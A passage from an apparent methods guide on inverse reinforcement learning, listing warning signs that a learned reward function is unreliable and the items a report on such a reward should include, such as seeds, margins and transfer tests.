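- The policy trained alongside the reward does well, but new policies fail or vary widely between random seeds.
- The learned reward keeps rising during training while the behaviour gets worse.
- The reward is highest in states that no demonstration came near.
- Refitting from another starting point gives different weights and an equally good fit.
- A small change in a toll, the discount factor or the units of a feature changes the plan.
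- In a changed environment, the reward does no better than a clone.

### What to report

- The features, their units, and any plausible features left out.
- The model of the demonstrator, including the assumed noise and discount factor.
- The range of rewards that fit, and the rule that selected one of them.
- The margins, in units that readers understand, and the smallest change that would alter the plan.
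- The accuracy of held-out predictions, next to a clone's.
- The results of retraining from scratch, including failed runs, the number of seeds, the algorithm and the length of training.
- The transfer results, with a description of what changed and scores for a clone and for the best possible policy if it is known. If there was no transfer test, the report should state that the reward is untested outside the original environment.
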